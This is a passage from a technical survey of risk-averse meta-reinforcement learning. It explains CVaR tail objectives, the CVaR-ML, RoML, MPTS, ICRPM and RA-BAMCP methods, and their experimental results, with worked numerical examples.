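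In the function problem, where the planner always looked one step ahead, increasing the number of particles from 8 to 32 made performance slightly worse. de Vries and colleagues suspect that the noise from using fewer particles made the agent try more varied inputs. If so, the agent still depended partly on accidental exploration, which a Bayes-optimal policy would not need. In both problems, performance soon levelled off and then declined slightly as training continued.

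The paper compared VariBASeD only with RL², which did not learn in that setup, possibly because it was poorly tuned. The results therefore show that planning can help in some problems, but not that VariBASeD is better than a well-tuned policy without a planner. VariBASeD can be tested without much compute, since each run used one graphics processor and most agents could finish training in a few hours on a consumer model, the NVIDIA RTX 4080.

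### Language models as the agent

A language model can also learn to explore over several attempts at a task. Its context window holds the record of earlier attempts, which serves as the history from which an agent forms its belief. Reinforcement learning for language models usually scores each attempt separately, so an attempt spent finding out how a puzzle works counts only as a failure. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) instead trains on the reward across several attempts at the same task. Related work on mathematical reasoning applies the Bayes-adaptive framework within a single answer, where the model may try one approach and then switch to another.

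Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of solving a puzzle each time it guesses. It can also use one attempt as a probe, which always fails but raises the chance of success on each later attempt to 0.9. If the model has only one attempt, guessing is better. Over three attempts, guessing gives 1.2 successes on average and probing first gives 1.8, so scoring the model on total successes favors probing.

A fair test has to give both models the same number of attempts. The guessing model solves 78% of puzzles at least once in three attempts, so beating its single-attempt score of 40% with three attempts would not show that a model had learned to explore. Better evidence would be that the model's second attempt depends on what the first one revealed, and that its success rate falls when the record of the first attempt is removed.

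## Training for the worst share of tasks

The training methods in the previous section all aim to raise the average return. To raise the task-level tail objective instead, which is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, a designer can keep the same policy, encoder and learning algorithm but has to change the mix of tasks that the agent learns from.

### Keeping the worst tasks in each batch

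CVaR-ML, which Greenberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this change in the most direct way. In each round of training, it:

1. draws $N$ tasks from the prior;
2. runs the agent for $M$ separate trials in each task and averages the returns, which estimates the task's expected return;
3. finds the $\alpha$-quantile of these $N$ averages;
4. passes the trials from tasks at or below the quantile to the usual training step, and discards the rest.

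With 100 tasks and $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent trains on the five tasks with the lowest average returns. It uses all the trials from those tasks, including those with high returns. CVaR-ML does not change the training step, so it can be combined with VariBAD, PEARL or any other meta-learner.

The same filter causes trouble in ordinary reinforcement learning, where there is only one task and the tail consists of unlucky trials.

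### Why a critic biases the tail gradient in ordinary RL

Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from each trial's return, and the difference determines whether the trial's actions become more likely. The baseline usually comes from a critic, a second network that predicts the expected return from the current state. If the objective is the mean return, the baseline reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average.

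Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed that CVaR is different. For a return $Z$ with a continuous distribution, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\psi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\, \nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(\text{trial}) \;\big|\; Z \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big].$$

The baseline here has to be VaR, the return at the edge of the tail. To see what goes wrong with another choice, suppose a change to the policy alters the probabilities of three possible returns as follows.

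| Return | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, VaR is 3. CVaR is (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.5 = 1.8 before the change and (0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 3) / 0.5 = 1.6 after it, so the change lowers the average over the worst half of trials by 0.2.

To predict this effect, the gradient method subtracts the baseline from each return of 3 or less, multiplies by the change in that return's probability, adds the results and divides by $\alpha$. With VaR as the baseline, the prediction is (−2 × 0.05 + 0 × −0.15) / 0.5 = −0.2, which is exactly right. If the baseline is instead a critic's prediction of the mean return, 4.5, the result is (−3.5 × 0.05 − 1.5 × −0.15) / 0.5 = +0.1, so training would favour a change that lowers CVaR.

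The baseline does not cancel because the total probability of returns of 3 or less has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6. The mean objective counts all three returns, and the changes in their probabilities always sum to zero, so the baseline cancels there.

Tamar and colleagues prove that omitting the baseline also causes an error, which can be arbitrarily large. Later methods for ordinary RL therefore had to either give up the critic or accept a biased gradient. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave up the critic and used an estimate of the quantile as its baseline.

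The gradient can vanish even with the correct baseline. If every trial in the worst fraction returns 1, then VaR is also 1, so the difference between return and VaR is always zero and the agent gets no learning signal, although better actions may exist. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that researchers often overlook this problem when they assume continuous rewards.

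### Why the critic is harmless when the tail consists of tasks

In the task-level objective, a policy can change how the agent handles a task but not how probable the task is. Each task in the tail contributes all its possible returns, good and bad. When the policy changes, the changes in the probabilities of these returns sum to zero within each task, so any baseline subtracted from the returns cancels out.

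Suppose the three returns above belong to a single task in the tail. The same policy change raises that task's expected return from 4.5 to 5.1. With a baseline of 4.5, the predicted effect is −3.5 × 0.05 − 1.5 × −0.15 + 5.5 × 0.10 = 0.6. With a baseline of 3, it is −2 × 0.05 + 0 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.6. Because the task's successful trials now count too, the agent can learn from them.

Greenberg and colleagues prove the general result. With $V_w$ for the expected return in task $w$, $q_\alpha$ for the $\alpha$-quantile of these expected returns and $c$ for the baseline, the gradient is

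$$\nabla_\psi\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V_w] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{trial}}\big[(Z - c)\, \nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(\text{trial} \mid w)\big] \;\Big|\; V_w \le q_\alpha\Big].$$

As the policy improves, some tasks leave the tail and others enter it, but this adds no term to the gradient. The tail always holds a share $\alpha$ of the probability, and every task at its edge has the same expected return, $q_\alpha$, so swapping one for another has no first-order effect.

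The theorem assumes that the return within each task has a continuous distribution and that the expected return varies continuously from task to task. The baseline must not depend on the policy's parameters. With only a handful of separate tasks, one task's expected return can overtake another's as the policy changes, and the objective has a kink at that point. A real critic can also introduce errors if the learning algorithm uses its estimates in place of later rewards, as PPO commonly does, but the mean objective has the same problem.

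The experiments also differ from the theorem in how they identify the tail. The theorem defines it by true expected returns, but CVaR-ML has to estimate them, and Greenberg and colleagues ran only one trial per task. A single low return can come from a hard task or bad luck. If the expected returns of two tasks differ by 5, and returns within each task are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, one trial of each will rank them in the wrong order 36% of the time. Averaging 16 trials per task reduces this to 8%.

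With one trial per task, the filter also discards successful trials in hard tasks, since their returns are high. The policy then affects which trials pass, as in ordinary RL, and the critic's bias can come back. The problem is small when returns depend much more on the task than on luck. Otherwise, a designer can pick the tasks using one set of trials and train on another, so that luck in the first set does not influence the second.

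The CVaR-ML gradient can be noisy even when it is unbiased, because the method runs $N$ tasks and learns from only about $\alpha N$ of them. This increases the gradient's variance by a factor of about $1/\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the method needs roughly 20 times as many trials to match the precision of training for the mean. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing tasks only from the tail could avoid this increase, but the designer does not know in advance which tasks are in the tail.

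### Oversampling hard tasks with RoML

RoML, the second algorithm in the same paper, learns where the hard tasks are and draws them more often. The designer chooses a family of task distributions $D_\phi$ that includes the prior $p$ as one member. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw tasks from the current $D_\phi$, with an optional share $\nu$ from the prior so that all kinds of task keep appearing.
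2. Run one trial in each task and train the agent on all of them.
3. Give each task an importance weight, $p(w)/D_\phi(w)$, which corrects for how much the sampler favours it. Use the weights to estimate the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the prior.
4. Take as a threshold either this quantile or the $\beta$-quantile of the current batch, whichever is higher.
5. Refit $\phi$ to the tasks at or below the threshold, counting each by its importance weight.

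The last two steps are the cross-entropy method, a standard way of sampling rare events. They use a separate level $\beta$, usually 0.2, because the tail may at first contain too few tasks for a fit. In a batch of 20 tasks from the prior, the worst 5% is one task and the worst 20% is four. As the sampler moves towards harder tasks, more of each batch falls below the $\alpha$-quantile, and that quantile sets the threshold.

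Suppose tasks differ in rainfall, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under the prior, and more rain always means a lower return. If the two worst tasks in the first batch of ten have rainfall of 2 and 3, the sampler's new mean is 2.5. In the next batch, a task with rainfall $x$ has weight $2.5\,e^{-0.6x}$, or 0.75 at a rainfall of 2 and 0.12 at 5. These weights make the refit target the tail of the prior, which at $\alpha = 0.05$ starts at a rainfall of 3.0 and has a mean of 4.0. Without them, repeated refits would keep shifting the sampler toward heavier rain.

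An exponential distribution with mean 4 draws tail tasks 47% of the time, compared with 5% under the prior. But RoML also trains on the other 53% of tasks, without reducing their weight. It therefore maximises the mean return under $D_\phi$, which equals the tail objective only if the family of distributions can match the tail exactly. The choice of family also matters if hard tasks occur at both very low and very high body mass, because a family with a single peak can oversample only one of the two groups.

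RoML also requires more of the designer than CVaR-ML, which only needs tasks drawn from the prior. The designer must know the prior's formula to compute the weights and must be able to choose the training tasks. Choosing tasks is easy in a simulator, and Greenberg and colleagues argue that it is often possible elsewhere, since someone training a driver can choose the roads and times of day. It is harder when tasks are unrelated and have no natural distance between them.

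When the base learner is VariBAD, the encoder trains on the same oversampled tasks as the policy, so the agent's belief shifts too. Suppose 30% of the taxi's real days are clear, but the sampler makes only 10% of its training days clear. After an on-time trip through the centre, the true posterior probability of "clear" is 0.46, whereas an encoder that had learned the correct posterior for the training mix would give 0.18. This pessimism suits a tail objective, but a designer who wants to use the belief as a forecast has to correct it for the change in the prior.

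### The bridge and the long way round

The navigation task described earlier, with its exposed bridge over an abyss, is called Khazad Dum. Greenberg and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.01$ and trained each agent on 5 million frames, with 30 random seeds. A trial has four episodes of 32 steps. Each step carries a penalty of up to 1/32, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses at most 1 per episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5/32.

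Rain affects the agent only on the bridge, where it adds noise to each movement and causes damage equal to three times the rain's intensity. The intensity has an exponential distribution with parameter 0.1. If 0.1 is the mean, the wettest 1% of tasks have an intensity above 0.46, and crossing the bridge then causes at least 1.38 in damage, which is more than the largest time penalty possible in an episode.

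CVaR-ML and RoML took the long way in every task and had higher returns in the worst 1% of tasks than VariBAD, which tried the bridge. RoML learned much faster than CVaR-ML, as expected from the variance result for such a small $\alpha$, and its average return was competitive with VariBAD's.

An agent that always takes the long way never steps onto the bridge, so it makes the same observations whatever the weather, and its belief about the rain should stay at the prior through all four episodes. It gives up the chance to find out that the day is dry and use the shorter route. As in example A, this information has no value in the bad tasks, because an agent that knew about a storm would take the long way anyway.

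RoML's sampler showed the same pattern, oversampling heavy rain during the first half of training, then moving back towards the prior once the agent avoided the bridge and rain no longer affected its return. The experiment is good evidence that tail training can produce robust exploitation. It does not test whether a tail-trained agent would gather information when that helps in the bad tasks, because an agent with no memory could walk the long way just as well.

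### Results in simulated locomotion

In MuJoCo, the agent has to adapt more actively. Greenberg and colleagues built 12 environments in which a cheetah, a humanoid or a four-legged "ant" faces tasks that differ in target speed, goal position, body mass or other physical properties. Each trial had two episodes of 200 steps. They set $\alpha = 0.05$, used 30 seeds and measured returns on 1,000 test tasks. They ran RoML on top of VariBAD in all 12 environments and on top of PEARL in the six cheetah environments, without changing the base learner's settings.

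The table gives six of these 18 comparisons, with standard deviations over seeds. "Tail" is the mean return in the worst 5% of tasks. In the 10D environments, ten physical properties vary at once.

| Environment and base learner | Tail, base | Tail, RoML | Mean, base | Mean, RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Mass, VariBAD | 1072 ± 16 | 1259 ± 19 | 1558 ± 32 | 1581 ± 32 |
| HalfCheetah-Body, VariBAD | 835 ± 30 | 935 ± 17 | 1616 ± 28 | 1582 ± 21 |
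| Humanoid-Mass, VariBAD | 1283 ± 18 | 1378 ± 20 | 1645 ± 22 | 1580 ± 17 |
| Ant-Body, VariBAD | 1365 ± 4 | 1368 ± 4 | 1476 ± 1 | 1472 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah-Body, PEARL | 800 ± 5 | 808 ± 6 | 1655 ± 6 | 1437 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah 10D (a), PEARL | 1140 ± 33 | 1141 ± 27 | 1843 ± 9 | 1783 ± 7 |

RoML had the higher tail return in all 18 comparisons. The largest gains are convincing, such as the 17% improvement on HalfCheetah-Mass, where the body's mass ranges from half to double the standard value. The humanoid learned to handle a heavy body by leaning forward so that gravity pulled it along. Other gains are smaller than the spread over seeds, such as those on Ant-Body and on HalfCheetah 10D (a) with PEARL. Averaging over 30 seeds can reveal a small difference, but a designer who trains one agent might not notice it.

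The mean return rose in five of the 18 comparisons, and Greenberg and colleagues suggest that hard tasks may sometimes make a useful curriculum. It fell in the other 13, occasionally by a lot. On HalfCheetah-Body with PEARL, the return rose by 8 points on the worst 5% of tasks but fell by about 230 on average across the other 95%. Few designers would accept that exchange, so those who train for the tail need to check both the tail return and the mean.

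CVaR-ML failed to learn in every cheetah environment, although its gradients are proven to be unbiased. The algorithm that worked only approximates the tail objective. On HalfCheetah-Mass, CVaR-ML's tail return was 38 and its mean return 113. More training did not help, so the cause was not simply slow learning. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that too few trials were left after filtering. Selecting tasks on a single trial may have added to the problem, because an agent that can barely run needs to see its rare successes.

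The sampler has to update its choice of tasks as the agent learns. In an ablation, Greenberg and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy method with a simple rule that memorised the worst 5% of the first 100 tasks and then trained the agent only on those. The tail return was lower than RoML's in all four environments tested and lower than plain VariBAD's in three. Those tasks were the worst for an untrained agent, which is weak evidence that they will be hard for a trained one.

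### Better estimates of the tail

Work since 2023 has mostly been about finding the hard tasks more accurately or with less computation. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, studied an earlier method that filters tasks much as CVaR-ML does, but with the gradient-based learner MAML. They describe training as a two-player game in which the leader picks the share of tasks on which the current parameters do worst, and the follower then updates the parameters on those tasks. Under smoothness conditions, they show that the process converges to a local equilibrium and bound how well the result carries over to new tasks.

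The paper's method, DR-MAML+, estimates the quantile from a smoothed distribution. It uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed loss with a narrow bell curve and adds the curves. The paper gives an error bound that shrinks in proportion to the width of the curves. This bound cannot hold for arbitrarily narrow curves, because the smoothed distribution then becomes the raw one and has the same error. Smoothing did give more accurate quantiles in the paper's measurements.

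However, a more accurate quantile can change training only a little, because it affects only how many of the worst tasks in the batch the filter keeps. In a test where a point robot navigates to one of 80 unseen goals, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and four runs, the tail return was −28.4 ± 0.86 for DR-MAML+, −28.9 ± 1.20 without smoothing and −29.2 ± 1.37 for plain MAML. These differences are within the spread over runs. The mean return improved more clearly, from −21.1 ± 0.69 with MAML to −19.2 ± 0.44 with DR-MAML+. At this $\alpha$, the method still has to evaluate twice as many tasks as it trains on.

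### Predicting which tasks are hard

To train on the worst 10% of tasks with 20 tasks per update, a filter has to run 200 tasks and discard 180. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the extra runs. Their method, model predictive task sampling (MPTS), runs only the 20. A small generative network learns from past rounds to predict the agent's loss in a task from the task's description, such as a target speed. The sampler draws a pool of candidate tasks, predicts the loss in each and chooses the most promising ones for training.

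The sampler chooses tasks based on both the predicted loss and the uncertainty of the prediction. If these have equal weight, a task with a predicted loss of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 ranks above one with a loss of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The sampler therefore explores the space of training tasks, which is separate from any exploration by the agent within a task. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a biased substitute for CVaR training. A follow-up, *Fast and Robust* (2025), combines posterior sampling with a preference for varied tasks, which keeps the batch from concentrating in one region.

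Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, dated October 2026, address a timing problem. The MPTS predictor learns how hard tasks were for the agent before its latest update, but the sampler uses these predictions to choose tasks for the agent after it. They show that the average error in the predicted losses $\hat\ell_t$ is at most

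$$\mathbb{E}_w\big|\hat\ell_t(w) - \ell_{t+1}(w)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}} + L\eta G,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ covers errors from limited data and an imperfect model, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ bounds the size of the gradients and $L$ bounds how quickly the losses change with the agent's parameters. More data can reduce the first term but not the second.

Their predictor, ICRPM, instead uses a transformer that learns to forecast the next round's losses from the current round's tasks and losses. It trains on the three most recent pairs of consecutive rounds already on record, with less weight on older pairs, and needs no extra trials. If the forecast captures the trend in the losses, the second term becomes $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\eta^2G^2$, where $\beta$ now measures how sharply the losses curve. With $L = G = \beta = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the error would fall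 from 1 to 0.05. The forecast has its own error, though, and the theory assumes a bound on that error without proving that the transformer achieves it.

The experiments covered three meta-RL problems and two in domain randomisation, where a policy trains on varied environments but does not adapt at test time. The table gives the mean return in the worst 10% of tasks over ten runs, with standard errors. The "filtered tail" column shows a baseline that runs tasks to find the worst ones. Wen and colleagues cite the CVaR-ML and RoML paper, among others, for this baseline.

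| Problem | Average training | Filtered tail | MPTS | ICRPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVel (meta-RL) | −209.9 ± 7.6 | −195.5 ± 8.4 | −184.0 ± 8.3 | −180.2 ± 6.4 |
| Walker2dVel (meta-RL) | −34.2 ± 20.7 | −26.0 ± 14.7 | −27.9 ± 19.1 | −1.5 ± 7.2 |
| ReacherPos (meta-RL) | −31.1 ± 5.4 | −26.5 ± 5.6 | −33.2 ± 8.0 | −27.8 ± 3.8 |
| LunarLander (randomisation) | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 265.8 ± 2.1 |
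| ErgoReacher (randomisation) | 70.1 ± 1.4 | 72.9 ± 1.0 | 75.7 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

ICRPM has the best score in four of the five problems, but its advantage over MPTS is clear only in the two without adaptation. On HalfCheetahVel the two methods are indistinguishable, and on Walker2dVel the gap of 26 is only slightly larger than its uncertainty. The evidence on training time is stronger. On Walker2dVel, ICRPM took 8% longer than average training and MPTS 7%, compared with 34% for the filtered tail. An ablation on LunarLander also supports the forecasting idea, since a simpler network trained to look ahead still beat MPTS, even when MPTS was given the same three rounds of history.

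Papers in this line of work label a tail by the share of tasks they leave out, so a CVaR level of 0.9 means the worst 10%. The reported level also differs from the share the agent trained on. In the meta-RL experiments, Wen and colleagues drew 30 candidate tasks and kept 20, so even a perfect predictor would have trained the agent on the worst two-thirds of tasks. To focus on the worst 10%, a designer would need to draw 200 candidates to keep 20, and the predictor would have to pick out rare tasks about which it has little data.

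Wen and colleagues also used ICRPM to choose prompts for training a 4-billion-parameter language model to solve arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy on the harder of two test sets was 55.7%, compared with 51.1% when the prompts were chosen at random. The sampler targeted puzzles of medium difficulty, with a success rate near one half, so the gain came from more efficient training and not from a tail objective.

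All the meta-RL results for ICRPM use MAML, which does not condition its policy on a belief. The sampler needs only a description of each task and the agent's loss on that task, so a designer could combine the sampler with VariBAD. VariBAD's encoder would then learn from a mix of tasks that changes every round, and its belief would reflect that mix instead of a fixed prior.

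## Planning against bad tasks and bad luck together

RoML and the samplers that followed it change how often an agent trains on each task, but they don't change the randomness within a task. The total-return tail objective accounts for both bad tasks and bad luck, and Rigter and colleagues showed how to plan for it in a BAMDP.

### An adversary with a limited budget

Their method builds on the dual form of CVaR, with its adversary who lowers the mean return. In a BAMDP, the adversary can multiply each task's prior probability by a factor $\delta(w)$ and the probability of each transition within the task by a factor $\xi_w$. Rigter and colleagues show that

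$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \min_{\delta,\,\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta,\xi}[Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta(w) \prod_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \xi_w(h_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for every task $w$ and every history, where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. The distorted probabilities must still sum to one. Both kinds of distortion use the same budget, because their product along any history cannot exceed $1/\alpha$.

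An agent faces one of two equally likely tasks. A coin flip decides its return, which is 0 or 8 in the bad task and 10 or 12 in the good task. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the cap is 2. The adversary reaches the cap by doubling the bad task's probability from 0.5 to 1, so it cannot also distort the coin flip, and CVaR is the bad task's mean return, 4. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the cap is 4. Doubling the bad task's probability leaves a factor of 2, which is enough to make a return of 0 certain, so CVaR falls to 0. The task-level CVaR is 4 in both cases, because the bad task's probability cannot rise above 1.

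The adversary's best choice can also leave the prior unchanged. Suppose the good task returns −2 or 24 instead, which keeps its mean at 11. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary lowers the expected return most by doubling the chance of bad luck in both tasks, which gives a CVaR of −1. The task-level CVaR is still 4 because the tasks' mean returns haven't changed. A task with a high average return can therefore make up much of the lower tail of total returns.

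Rigter and colleagues write each transition factor as a function of only the current state, action and next state. The equality holds in general only if the factors can also depend on the history, as they do in the formula above. For example, the total of two fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, has a CVaR of −1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. An adversary that must distort both flips by the same factor can lower the mean total only to about −0.83.

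The adversary here distorts a prior the designer chose. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole and Zamani, 2026) studies a harsher case, in which the prior is the least favourable possible, and bounds the CVaR of regret. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its task.

### Carrying the budget in the state

A planner cannot easily optimise over the distortions of every task at once. Rigter and colleagues therefore turn the problem into a two-player game, extending a method that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 for a single known MDP. The state contains the ordinary state $s$, the belief $b$ and a number $y$, which starts at $\alpha$ and keeps track of the adversary's remaining budget. After the agent chooses an action, the adversary chooses a factor $\xi(s')$ for each possible next state. No factor can exceed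 $1/y$. Once the next state is known, $y$ becomes $y\,\xi(s')$. The value of the game satisfies

$$V(s,b,y) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\, T^+(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V\big(s', b', y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big\},$$

where $T^+$ is the transition probability averaged over the belief and $b'$ is the updated belief.

In the earlier taxi example, the first trip through the centre is late with probability 0.48. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the adversary doubles this probability to 0.96. If the taxi is late, $y$ rises to 1 and the adversary has no budget left, so the agent maximises its mean return for the rest of the day. If the taxi arrives on time, $y$ falls to about 0.04 and the agent must be very cautious. This is why an agent that applies CVaR once to the total becomes more risk-averse after good luck.

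In this game, the adversary can distort the prior only indirectly, through the transitions. The agent's belief in a clear day is 0.125 after a late trip and 0.46 after an on-time one. Weighted by the distorted probabilities of a late trip (0.96) and an on-time trip (0.04), these beliefs average 0.14, compared with the original prior of 0.3. Doubling the chance of a late trip therefore also makes a congested day more likely.

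Because the belief changes within the game, the agent can plan to gather information and use it later. The agent also carries $y$ forward after each observation instead of resetting it to $\alpha$. Resetting it led the lottery player described earlier to refuse free information.

### Where the game overstates CVaR

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the game's value can be higher than the CVaR of any real policy, and lists Rigter and colleagues' BAMDP version among the affected methods. The adversarial formula in the previous subsection is still valid for a fixed policy, but the error appears when a planner uses the game to choose the policy.

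The difference is that an agent in the game can see $y$, so it can respond to how the adversary has used its budget. Suppose two tasks are equally likely and the first observation reveals which one the agent faces. In task 1, the agent can take a sure 5 or flip a coin for 0 or 30. Task 2 returns 10 whatever the agent does. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a plan to take the sure 5 has a CVaR of 5, because task 1 makes up the worst half of outcomes. A plan to flip the coin also has a CVaR of 5, because the worst half is then split equally between lost flips, which return 0, and trials of task 2, which return 10. Choosing between the two plans at random also gives 5.

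In the game, the agent does better. If the adversary makes task 1 certain, it has no budget left for bad luck, so the agent flips the coin and expects 15. If the adversary leaves task 1 at 0.5 and saves its budget for the coin, the agent takes the sure 5. The adversary does best by giving task 1 a probability of 0.6, which makes both options worth 5. The value of the game is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, although no real policy has a CVaR above 5. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) introduces the term "CVaR evaluation gap" for this kind of discrepancy, which is 2 here.

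Methods that keep the reward so far in the state, in place of $y$, avoid the problem. They use another formula for CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \max_z \Big\{ z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - Z,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For each threshold $z$, the planner minimises the expected shortfall below $z$, which is an ordinary expected-value problem. It then chooses the best threshold. At $z = 10$, both plans in the example have an expected shortfall of 2.5, so the formula gives the correct value, 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5. But the reward so far can take many values, so an exact calculation takes a lot of computation.

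A designer who uses the game should run the resulting policy many times to measure its CVaR, instead of relying on the planner's own estimate. Rigter and colleagues did this, so the flaw does not invalidate their scores.

### Searching part of the game

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the adversary chooses its factors from a continuous range. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, RA-BAMCP, therefore explores only promising parts of the game by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from repeated simulations. Each simulation:

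1. follows the tree from the current state, choosing the agent's actions with high estimated values and the adversary's distortions with low ones, with some preference for options it has rarely tried;
2. draws each next state from the distorted probabilities, then updates the belief and $y$;
3. completes the trial with a simple default policy when it reaches a new part of the tree;
4. uses the resulting return to update the value estimates along its path.

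At each of the adversary's turns, the tree starts with one distortion and adds more as visits accumulate. After $N$ visits it holds roughly $N^{0.2}$ of them, which is 4 after 1,000 visits and 10 after 100,000. Because the choice of distortions matters when there are so few, RA-BAMCP selects them by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a smooth statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the distortions tried so far and their estimated values, then adds the distortion for which the predicted value minus twice the model's uncertainty is lowest.

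The algorithm ran 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one. To test whether Bayesian optimisation helped, Rigter and colleagues also ran a version that added distortions at random, with twice as many simulations to make the amount of computation comparable. In their driving problem, described below, the random version's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.03$ was 16.1, against 23.5 for the full method. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the difference was much smaller, 26.8 against 27.8.

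### Results in betting and driving

The first test was the six-round betting game described earlier. In the second, a car crosses a road network with four types of road. Each section takes a fast, medium or slow time, with probabilities the agent does not know. Highways take 1, 2 or 18 units of time, while small lanes take 7, 7 or 8. The agent earns 80 for reaching the destination, minus the time taken.

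Every type of road has a Dirichlet prior with counts of 1, 1 and 0.4 for fast, medium and slow. A highway section is therefore slow with probability 0.17 and takes 4.25 on average, compared with 7.17 for a lane. After one slow section, the probability that the next highway section is slow rises to 0.41 and its expected time to about 8.3, so lanes become the better choice. The car can therefore use what it learns on early sections later in the journey.

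Rigter and colleagues ran each policy for 2,000 trials, drawing a new task from the prior each time. The table shows the CVaR at the level each method was optimised for, with standard errors. The last row is BAMCP, which plans for the mean return and is the planner that RA-BAMCP extends.

| Method | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
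| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 ± 0.02 | 20.1 ± 1.0 | 23.5 ± 0.2 | 27.8 ± 0.2 |
| Value iteration on the BAMDP | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 20.8 ± 1.0 | too slow | too slow |
| Value iteration on the average task | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 19.3 ± 1.0 | 20.7 ± 0.7 | 20.4 ± 0.4 |
| Policy gradient for CVaR | 2.90 ± 0.06 | 19.9 ± 1.0 | 23.9 ± 0.1 | 24.7 ± 0.4 |
| BAMCP (mean return) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 17.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.6 | 21.5 ± 0.5 |

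RA-BAMCP is the only method that does well in all four columns, but its advantage varies. In the betting game at $\alpha = 0.2$, the four methods that optimise CVaR are too close to rank. In driving, RA-BAMCP has its clearest advantage at $\alpha = 0.2$, but the policy gradient method scored slightly higher at $\alpha = 0.03$. Optimising CVaR lowered the mean return in driving from 50.2 with BAMCP to 38.3 with RA-BAMCP at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 29.6 at $\alpha = 0.03$.

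The betting result for the average task shows why uncertainty about the task matters for the tail. Planning for the average task replaces the unknown chance of winning with its mean, 10/11, and treats every round as independent. The probability of losing the first three rounds is then (1/11)³, or about 0.08%. Under the actual prior it is about 3.5%, because one loss makes unfavourable odds more likely. A planner that treats rounds as independent therefore assigns long losing streaks far too little probability for them to affect the worst 3% of trials.

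The method does not yet scale to large problems. RA-BAMCP took 18 to 79 seconds per betting trial and more than 200 seconds per drive of at most ten moves. Value iteration on the betting BAMDP took about 8,600 seconds but only has to run once. The policy gradient method took about ten hours to train for driving but can act quickly once trained.

RA-BAMCP also limits the choice of prior. BAMCP saves time by drawing one task at the start of each simulation and keeping it throughout, so it never computes a posterior inside the tree. RA-BAMCP needs the belief-averaged transition probabilities to work out which distortions the adversary is allowed to make, so it must compute the posterior at every new part of the tree. That is easy with the count-based beliefs in these tests but slow with complex priors. Rigter and colleagues suggest using neural networks to guide the search or to replace it with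 a trained policy.

### What the agent does above the tail

Once a trial is certain to end above the tail, the agent's remaining choices don't affect CVaR. Suppose 10% of trials return 0 whatever the agent does. In the others, the agent can take a sure 20 or flip a coin for 10 or 60. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is 0 either way, but the mean return is 18 with the sure option and 31.5 with the coin flip.

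In the game, the adversary breaks this tie by moving all the probability to the trials that return 0, which leaves $y = 0$ in the others. There the cap $1/y$ is infinite, so the adversary can make the worst outcome of any later action certain, and the agent takes the sure 20. An agent that has just discovered it is in a good task may therefore act as if everything from then on will go wrong, and gain little from the discovery.

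Policy-gradient training does not solve this problem. Trials above VaR have zero weight in the CVaR gradient, so the agent learns nothing from them about how to use a good start.

To fix this, Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, propose a planner that first finds the optimal CVaR, then chooses the policy with the best expected value among those that attain it. The agent begins cautiously and takes more risk once this can no longer worsen the CVaR. The method achieved a lower expected cost than the earlier planner, with the same CVaR, in all four domains tested, including a road network with journey times based on real traffic-sensor data.

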